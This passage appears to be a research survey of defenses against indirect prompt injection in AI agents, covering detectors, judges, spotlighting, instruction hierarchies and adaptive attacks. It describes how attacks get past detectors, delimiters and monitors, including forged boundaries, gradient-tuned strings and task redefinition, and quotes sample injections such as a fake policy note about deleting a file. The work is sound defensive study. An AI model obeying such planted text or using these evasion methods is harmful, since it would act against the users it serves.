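A detector that receives only the email computes a function of *m* alone, so it gives the same output both times. If it flags the email, the summary omits a legitimate question, perhaps from a customer. If it passes the email, the assistant's model has to make the decision. If a text should be flagged in a share *p* of the situations where it appears, any detector that always gives the same output for that text will be wrong in at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* of those situations, regardless of how much data it is trained on.

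The same is true of the sentence about deleting a planning file. If it came from the company's records department, and the employee had asked the assistant to carry out that department's requests, the assistant should delete the file. Giving the detector the sender's address would let it distinguish that case from the outsider's invitation, but not the two email cases from each other, because they have the same sender and differ only in the user's request.

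Many ordinary requests leave decisions to the text an agent reads. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests by how much they specify. Some name the action and all its details, some name the action but take the details from a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document calls for. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last type. He and colleagues put the extreme case outside the scope of their own defense, where a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only has to add an item, and a detector has nothing to recognise because the item looks like every other one on the list.

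Training can make up for some of the missing context if the detector is used in only one kind of application. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a detector on examples written with the context in mind and report far fewer false positives and false negatives on their own test sets.

### Giving a judge the user's request

A larger model can take the context as input. *LlamaFirewall* includes an experimental judge called AlignmentCheck, which runs after each step the agent takes. The judge receives the user's request, a record of the agent's steps so far, and the latest action, and decides whether that action serves the request. In one published run, the user asked for feedback on two colleagues' websites. The agent opened the first site and then a third site the user never mentioned, and the judge flagged the second action. The two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

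On the AgentDojo recordings, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, while Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 7.5%. AlignmentCheck also lowered utility more, from 47.7% to 43.1%. Together, the two defenses reduced the attack success rate to 1.75% and utility to 42.7%.

The judge has to be a capable model. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of hijacked agents with a 2.5% false alarm rate, while the smallest Llama models raised many more false alarms. In one example, the smallest, a one-billion-parameter model, correctly flagged a hijacked shopping agent but gave a confused explanation about a failed product search.

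This kind of judge would have a good chance of stopping the deletion in the calendar example, because moving a meeting doesn't involve deleting files. It would have more trouble when the attacker changes only the details of an action the user requested. The judge is instructed to let an action pass when in doubt, and to accept actions that are related to the request even if they don't directly serve it. These rules reduce false alarms, but they could also let a bill payment go to the wrong account, because the payment is still closely related to the user's request.

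Attackers can also aim an injection at the judge. Meta's developers reduce this risk by withholding tool results and giving the judge only what the agent wrote and did. The agent may still repeat an attacker's words in its reasoning, so the developers suggest scanning that text with Prompt Guard first.

Kariyappa and Suh found that a model can be much better at noticing conflicting instructions than at handling them during a task. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. As the number of unrelated exchanges between the two grew from one to eight, the share of correct English answers fell from 61.7% to zero. When they asked the same model only whether the messages conflicted, it was right nearly every time. A separate check can therefore help even if the judge is no more capable than the agent. With GPT-5.3, their best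 monitor cut rule violations by 86% under fixed attacks and by 45% once the attacks adapted to it.

### What the impossibility results prove

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that filters which judge text by its meaning face an undecidable problem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. A model can receive or produce a program as text, and whether that text is harmful can depend on what the program does. No filter can therefore judge all such text correctly.

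The proof assumes programs with no limit on their length or running time, and a filter that always answers and is never wrong. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that blocks every program it can't analyse within a second, or one that makes occasional mistakes.

Their other two arguments are more practical. If a user gets the model to encode its answer with a key that the filter lacks, the filter can't tell a harmful message from a harmless one. An attacker can also ask for harmless parts and combine them into something harmful. For example, code that lists files, code that encrypts them and code that displays a message are all ordinary, but together they can make ransomware. This works even if the filter judges every part correctly, as long as it judges them separately.

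Glukhov and colleagues considered a user who tries to get forbidden content out of a model and can combine the parts themselves. In indirect prompt injection the attacker is absent, so the agent has to combine the parts, as with the two passages about "the usual cleanup". A filter that checked both passages together could in principle detect this attack.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter with less computing power than the model it guards. The attacker hides a harmful prompt in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic construction that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has enough computing power to open it, but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from a harmless prompt.

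This result shows that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are models that no such filter can protect. It doesn't show that any particular chatbot would solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would need about as much compute as the model, and it would still need to see the user's request to judge the two email cases correctly.

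These worst-case results prove that some input will defeat the filter, but they don't measure how often the filter errs on ordinary traffic. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that perfect detection of computer viruses is undecidable, yet antivirus programs have caught many viruses since. A detector that stops 97.5% of known attacks with 1% false alarms is consistent with these theorems.

The separation score of Zverev and colleagues is an average, so it describes typical behaviour and gives no guarantee about the worst case. It also assumes someone has already decided which text is instruction and which is data, and that decision is the hard part when a user asks an assistant to answer the morning's email.

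Attackers don't send typical inputs or have unlimited computing power, so neither the averages nor the theorems predict how well a detector will resist attacks. Measuring that requires tests in which someone tries to beat the detector. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded once an automated attacker could rewrite them.

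## Ranking instructions by source

A developer can let the model read everything and tell it whose instructions take priority, instead of trying to keep hostile text out. In the calendar assistant, the system prompt would rank highest, then the employee's request, then the invitation. The model could read the note about deleting the planning file without acting on it, because the invitation ranks below the employee's request. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. The developer can describe it in the prompt, or the company that makes the model can train it to follow the hierarchy.

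### Warnings and delimiters

The simplest way to rank instructions by source is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injection that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model replied with the keyword alone, not if it mentioned the keyword in a normal summary. With no defense, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 60% of the documents, and adding the warning barely changed that rate.

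Delimiters worked better, cutting the attack success rate by about half. The developer puts a symbol at each end of the document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between the symbols. But an attacker who knows the closing symbol can type it in the document, so that whatever follows appears to be outside it, much as a typed quotation mark ends a name early in SQL injection. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters for this reason.

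The researchers also added worked examples of injections and correct responses to the prompt, which brought the attack success rate below 5%. They don't put much trust in that figure, because the same people wrote both the examples and the test attacks, using the same knowledge of what attacks look like.

### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues use "spotlighting" for any method that makes the origin of a text more obvious to the model. Delimiters mark only the start and end of the text, while datamarking marks it throughout by replacing every space with a symbol, so the invitation might begin "Project^meeting^on^Thursday". The system prompt explains that text marked this way is data.

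Datamarking reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.1% when the task was to summarize documents. When the task was to answer questions about them, the rate was 8.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on four standard language tests with marked text as with plain text.

An attacker could write an injection without spaces, or learn the symbol and try to imitate the developer's formatting. To prevent this, the developer can generate a new marker for every request and insert it at random positions. The chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* is 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. A secret marker makes it very hard to pass off a document as the developer's own words, but it can't make the model ignore instructions in a correctly marked document. The model may still act on the note in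 the invitation, even though the note is correctly marked.

The developer can also encode the entire document, for example in Base64. On GPT-3.5 Turbo this reduced the attack success rate to zero for summaries and 1.8% for questions, but the model made many mistakes when reading encoded text. GPT-4 read it well. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, is a poor choice because applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can submit a command already in ROT13, and the defense will turn it back into plain English. Hines and colleagues recommend Base64, which they describe as one-way. Anyone can decode it, but its output contains no spaces, so an attacker would have a much harder time getting it to produce a readable command.

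Hines and colleagues had no clear explanation for why spotlighting works. Google tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, which makes the model less likely to respond to them. If that is right, the good results against "forget your instructions" may not carry over to a polite note about company policy, which has no trigger phrase to break up.

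### Repeating the request

In the sandwich defense, the application repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. The calendar assistant would read the employee's request, then the invitation, then the request again.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-Mini in the OpenAI paper *IH-Challenge* (2026). Repeating the instruction made the model more robust but slightly less capable. They then tried the sandwich and several other add-on defenses on a version of the model they had trained to follow the hierarchy. There the gains were small, the losses in capability were larger, and some defenses made the model less robust.

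Repeating the user's task can help because a long document may have pushed it far back in the model's input. But the employee only asked to move a meeting, and repeating that request adds no instruction to leave the planning file alone.

### Training on conflicts

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and both above tool output. They wanted the model to follow lower-ranked instructions only when these fit the higher-ranked ones, and called those that fit "aligned" and the rest "misaligned". For example, an assistant that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but shouldn't sell a car for a dollar if the customer tells it to.

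For aligned instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". It places the pieces at different ranks and trains the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it trains the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

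To cover indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues took existing examples of a model browsing the web and added attacks to the search results. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write attacks that confused the original model. The correct answer in each example stayed the same as before the attack was added. They simplified their scheme by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, although by their definition a link labelled "click here for the score" is aligned with a user who wants the score.

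The trained model was up to 63% more robust on the main tests. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of its training, including injections from tools other than the browser. Stating the same ranking in a system message helped an untrained model much less. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

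### StruQ and SecAlign

Some applications need only two ranks, one for the developer's prompt and one for the data. For these, *StruQ* (2024) proposes something close to the parameterized query that Willison wanted. A front end, which is ordinary code, puts the prompt and the data in separate slots marked by reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developer then trains the model to follow only the prompt, using examples in this format, including some with instructions in the data slot.

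The front end is code, so it can reliably delete a fixed token. Whether the model ignores an instruction in the data slot still depends on what it learned in training.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the slots and the filter but changes the training. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function, and the data describes a function that checks for prime numbers, followed by the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The training pairs the preferred answer, the function, with a rejected answer about dinosaurs. A program can make these examples without human labour by attaching an instruction from one ordinary training example to the data of another. It appends the instruction alone in 90% of cases, and in the other 10% it first imitates the end of a finished answer so that the instruction looks like a new task.

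The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, minimizes a loss for each input *x* with preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before this training began, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss approaches but never reaches zero, so the training makes the rejected answer less likely but still possible.

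*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that both methods reduce the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, then presents stronger attacks designed to break such defenses. The methods suit a program that only summarizes or translates, since it should never follow instructions in the data, but an assistant that answers email can't ignore all such instructions.

An agent may need more ranks than the system, the user and the tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five ranks. The training gives more weight to violations of the top ranks, because a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rule does more harm than one that overrides a minor preference.

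### IH-Challenge

OpenAI now uses four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) lists three ways training on conflicting instructions can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is hard, not because it chose the wrong instruction. A model that judges the answers may make mistakes. And the trained model may learn to score well by refusing everything.

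Guo and colleagues built the IH-Challenge dataset to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. A short Python program checks the answer. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It writes a message, gets feedback on whether the message made the current model break the instruction, and revises it until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass the check. As the model improves, the attacker has to find messages that are harder for it to handle correctly.

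In one family of tasks, the model fails if it refuses a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left this family out, the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training on the full set raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Most of these benchmarks test conflicts between a system or developer message and a user message. For injections in tool output, the model's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks on agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes such injections. Human attackers who could revise their messages still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks they tried.

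The training also made the model's chat performance slightly worse. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat requests fell from 71% to 66%, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which they seem to contradict. Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions, which seems fairer.

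### Early measurements

Models from 2024 were bad at ranking instructions by source. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six of them simple contradictions, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. When there was only one such instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system's instruction over the user's in only 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases on average. They often followed their own habits instead. For instance, all six preferred lowercase to capitals.

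*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including tasks with tool output. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, scored 91.9% when instructions did not conflict and 70.0% when they did. The best open model scored 48% on conflicting instructions. When an attacker's instruction came after the normal content of a tool result, GPT-4o scored 62.5% and GPT-4o mini scored zero.

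### IH-Benchmark

Newer models do much better on average, but they vary enormously. In July 2026, McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer published *IH-BENCHMARK*, which tested 32 model configurations five times each.

The benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without. In 499 of the conflicts, the system prompt sets a rule and the user asks the model to break it. In the other 1,824, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool result contains an instruction that interferes with the request. Some of these scenarios are fixed conversations, and others run in simulators of a coding agent, a shop assistant and a health-support agent, where the model chooses its own tool calls. The model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranked requirement. It doesn't have to finish the user's task, but when McCauley and colleagues checked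 10,000 passes from the tool scenarios, the model had fully or mostly finished the task in 96% of them.

Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4. The table shows results for five of the models. Its last three columns divide the tool scenarios by how strongly the system prompt warned the model about tool output.

| Model | System over user | User over tool | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
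|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

On average, models resisted users better than they resisted tool output, and a developer can't infer a model's resistance to one from its resistance to the other. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at upholding the system prompt against users, but Grok followed more than a third of the instructions in tool results and Claude followed none.

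Warnings raised the average score on tool output from 63.4% to 76.2%, so a rule in the prompt is worth having, but its value depends on the model. Grok and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had nearly the same score without a warning, but the detailed warning raised Grok's score by 58 points and Nova's by less than four.

Resistance also varied with what the injected instruction asked for. Models refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time and to disclose another ticket's details 86.8% of the time. They resisted instructions to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time, and instructions to switch the language of the answer only 45.9% of the time. Safety training may explain part of the gap, since the instructions that models resisted best resemble recognised kinds of harm. If so, an office assistant would be more vulnerable, because deleting a file is often a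 normal part of its work.

The models also often broke system-prompt rules against using tools. When the system prompt prohibited all tool calls and the user asked for something that needed one, the models obeyed only 53.2% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time.

Claude's perfect score over more than 9,000 trials is strong evidence about attacks like those in the benchmark. But McCauley and colleagues generated the trials in advance from templates, with 28 types of requirement and four ways of presenting the injected instruction, and an attacker can present it in other ways. The presentation mattered for most other models. Average compliance was 75.4% when the instruction simply followed the tool's content, and 64.0% when it came with imitation boundaries, an acknowledgement of the content, and a request to pause the original task.

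### Three stages of following a hierarchy

A single score doesn't show why a model obeyed the wrong instruction. Kariyappa and Suh at NVIDIA divide following ranked instructions into three stages: finding the relevant instructions in the input, resolving any conflict between them by rank, and carrying out the result. They tested conflicts between a system message and a user message, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges inserted between the two. They then used another model to read the reasoning behind each failure and identify the earliest stage that went wrong.

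The failures differed by model and task. With formatting rules and no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B mostly found both instructions but chose the wrong one. As the conversation grew longer, it more often missed the system's rule altogether. Gemma 4 31B showed the same shift but failed less often. When the system message protected a secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed at the last stage.

In one example of a last-stage failure, a system message contains a secret code and forbids the model to output it. A user asks for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning includes the rule that the secret code must not appear, but the pseudocode it then writes contains the code. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning isn't a perfect record of what a model computes, but here the decision in the reasoning was correct and the answer contradicted it.

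The largest decline was Gemma's fall to zero in the English-only test described earlier. The conflict in that test came from a user's request, not from an injection in a tool result. But as an agent reads long pages, its instructions also move further back in its context, so developers should probably test it on long tasks as well as short ones.

A check may cover only some of these stages. Kariyappa and Suh tried a monitor that looks for conflicts in the input while the model works on its answer. It added 17% to the typical response time, but it can't detect when a model makes the right decision and then fails to carry it out. A monitor that checks the draft answer can detect this, but it added 48% to the response time. Either monitor reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero.

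### When nothing conflicts

Even if a model completed all three stages perfectly, and so settled every conflict in favour of the higher-ranked instruction, some injections would still succeed because they don't create a conflict.

The rule that Guo and colleagues wrote down makes this easy to see. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions of rank *i*. Starting from the highest rank, the set of acceptable responses becomes

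*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if some response satisfies both, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise

In the calendar example, any response that moves the meeting to Friday satisfies the employee's request. The note in the invitation contains an instruction to delete the planning file. A response can do both, so the rule, read literally, requires the model to move the meeting and delete the file.

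OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, as its announcement also says that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. Kariyappa and Suh avoid the problem by defining conflict more broadly, so that an action conflicts with the employee's request if it goes beyond what the employee authorized. McCauley and colleagues likewise give tool output no authority to add tasks. Deleting the file then counts as a violation, but the model has to work out what the employee authorized, and employees rarely spell that out.

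An attacker can try to influence that judgment with a false claim rather than an instruction. For example, the attacker might write in the invitation that the calendar can't save a new date while the old planning file exists. If the model treats this as true, it may delete the file as a necessary step in the employee's own request, while still ranking its sources correctly. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found similarly presented a licence fee as the normal fix for an error.

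A false fact may do harm without prompting the agent to take any extra action. If someone asks an agent to pay an invoice that lists an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the request exactly and still send the money to the attacker.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in tool output, as Wallace and colleagues did, would help with the original note but not with these claims. It would also stop the assistant from working through a to-do list that the employee asked it to complete. Some tool results do have authority. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a permission checker whose decisions the model must respect under the system prompt. A document that only claims to contain such a decision has no authority, but its text may look the same, and the model has to tell the two apart.

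### A tendency, not a permission

Wallace and colleagues compare the problem to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Their solution borrows the idea of privilege levels. A processor enforces these levels by checking a program's level and blocking protected operations from ordinary programs. A language model has no such check, so giving an instruction a higher rank only changes how likely each next token is.

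The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to trust roles even from data not designed to teach this, because in most recorded conversations the model does what the system message says. If an application pastes a retrieved document into the system message, this training makes the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that document. Forged role markers in a tool result can have the same effect, and Ye and colleagues found that text that merely sounds like a user can too.

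Hines and colleagues describe a comparable problem in early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the conversation. Moving the tones to a higher frequency prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate them and made free long-distance calls. Later networks carried control signals on a separate channel that callers couldn't reach. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separate channel for language models, but see no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

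## Attackers who adapt to the defense

Most of the success rates reported so far come from static benchmarks, which use attacks written without regard to the defense. A real attacker can notice that a text has failed and write another. Researchers learned how much this matters from image recognition, where many defenses withstood fixed attacks but failed against adapted ones. Ma and colleagues recount that a later study broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

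### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to working, selects the most promising, and adjusts how the next batch is written. The loop has four common versions.

Gradient attacks need access to the model's weights. The attacker chooses an output that would mean success, such as the start of a call to the delete tool, and adds a string *S* to the injected instruction. The aim is to minimize

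L<sub>attack</sub>(*S*) = −log P( target output | user's request, injected instruction + *S* )

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the target output. The attacker uses its gradient as a guide to which tokens of *S* to replace, tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tunes 20 tokens over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The resulting string is usually gibberish. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable on text because a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. They used GCG on only one defense.

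In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. It sends a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each case and updated the attacker model's weights to favour attacks that scored well. They also gave this model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

The search version doesn't change the weights. A program keeps a pool of past attempts and shows some of them, with the agent's responses, to a language model that writes new variants. Another model grades each variant from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure wouldn't show which failures came close. The program sorts the pool by length and diversity so that it doesn't fill up with copies of one idea.

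People can also run the loop by hand, and they often do it better than the programs.

### Twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the results of their attacks on twelve defenses. The paper is in the programme of USENIX Security 2026. Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded against them in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively. The other ten are at least partly meant to stop prompt injection.

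Two of the ten defenses, spotlighting and the sandwich defense, work through the prompt. Fixed attacks on them had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Among the models trained to resist injection, StruQ failed in every case, usually because the attacker imitated a system prompt. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign meant for agents, rose from 2% to 96%. Three detectors (Protect AI's, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) let through more than 90% of the attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%.

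The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, the document has probably taken control. The attacker got around this by redefining the task instead of overriding it. For example, a model asked to judge a text's sentiment would read that its job was to sort spam, with sentiment as one clue. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

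MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from an instruction in the tool results. The search attack had a 76% success rate without any information about MELON. When the attacker knew the design, it wrote harmful instructions that applied only if the agent wasn't summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

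One text that got past Protect AI's detector is nearly the same as the note in the calendar invitation. The text says that a new company policy requires every rescheduling to be logged by deleting a tracking file. An automated search found this text using only feedback on earlier attempts, without a phrase list or detector manual.

The results also depend on the model behind the defense. The table gives figures for two models on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 cases, with up to 800 queries per case, and measured utility on the full benchmark without attacks.

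| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
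| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

With no defense (the first row), the search attack raised the success rate on Gemini from 30% to 100%, so much of the increase in the other rows comes from a stronger attack on the model, not from bypassing the defense. The difference between a defense's row and the first row shows what that defense contributed. Spotlighting stopped 1% of the search attacks on Gemini. PIGuard stopped 29% but nearly halved the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

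The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who tested only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model didn't need a defense.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini figures but not GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with no loss of utility. They expect that a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which may be right, since results varied a lot from run to run. But if spotlighting makes attackers need a larger budget, it is still useful.

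Most successful attacks took few queries. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense.

### The human contest

Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with 40 challenges. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as making the agent send a certain email. Contestants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. Shorter texts earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. The contestants weren't told whether a defense was present.

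Attacks succeeded 265 times against spotlighting, 178 times against the sandwich defense and 69 times against MELON. The success rate per submission was often low, but it varied widely between models. With spotlighting, it was 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 1% on GPT-5 Mini.

The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower without spotlighting, at 28.8%. For Prompt Guard, the rate was also lower without the defense, at 9.3% compared with 23.8%. It would be wrong to conclude that these defenses help attackers, because the contestants differed in skill, not everyone tried every challenge, and some people may have submitted the same text repeatedly.

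Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people tried separately while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. A company that tests its agent with one automated attack or one human tester will therefore probably miss some weaknesses.

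### Attacks that use the model's weights

In two earlier papers from 2025, the attacker had full access to the model. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Against each defense, the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases.

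The paper is most useful for its account of how to adapt a gradient attack to different defenses. Against a detector, the attacker adds a second goal to the loss:

L = α L<sub>attack</sub> + (1 − α) L<sub>detect</sub>

L<sub>detect</sub> falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless, and α sets the balance between the two goals. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

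Another defense blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches the gibberish that GCG produces. To get past it, Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that builds a more readable string from left to right. A third defense has a model paraphrase each document before the agent reads it, to disrupt any finely tuned string. Against this defense, they tuned one string to make the agent obey the attacker and another to make the paraphrasing model copy out the first.

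The models were weak even for 2025. Zhan and colleagues also compare the adaptive attacks only with fixed attacks, which succeeded just 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, and not with optimized attacks on the same undefended agent. As with Gemini, some of the increase must come from the stronger attack alone.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) did include that baseline in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They retested StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had tested them mainly with a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, roughly the share of cases in which the model did the attacker's task correctly. They used seven language tasks for one benchmark and multiple-choice exam questions for the other.

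| Model | Language tasks, GCG | Language tasks, adapted GCG | Exam questions, GCG | Exam questions, adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Both defenses delete their reserved tokens from the data, so Jia and colleagues searched the model's vocabulary for ordinary tokens with the most similar embeddings and used those to imitate the boundary between prompt and data. The filter does not delete these tokens, but the model may treat them much like the reserved ones.

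SecAlign still stopped about half of the adapted attacks on the language tasks, but it reduced the model's score on those tasks from 0.65 to 0.48. The GCG tests covered only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other, because the attack takes so much computation. The imitation boundary didn't help handwritten attacks on SecAlign, so knowing about a defense doesn't guarantee a better attack.

Jia and colleagues also attacked Attention Tracker, which monitors whether a model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to something in the data. On the language tasks, it caught every fixed attack. It missed 66% of attacks when the attacker could tune the text just before the injected instruction, and 96% when the attacker could also tune the instruction. Tuning the instruction helped the attacker because the data no longer appeared to contain a clear instruction.

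### An attacker with little feedback

An attacker who plants text in a web page does not have the model's weights or a score for each attempt. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, assumes an attacker closer to this one. Its attacker knows what kinds of defense exist but not which one the agent uses, and learns only how many times the planted text succeeded. Someone trying to redirect payments could get that count by checking a bank account.

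The attacker starts with texts from published attacks. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a ranked list of the attempts so far, guesses what kind of defense might be stopping them, and writes one new text. This text has to work for several user requests, because an attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker gets six rounds.

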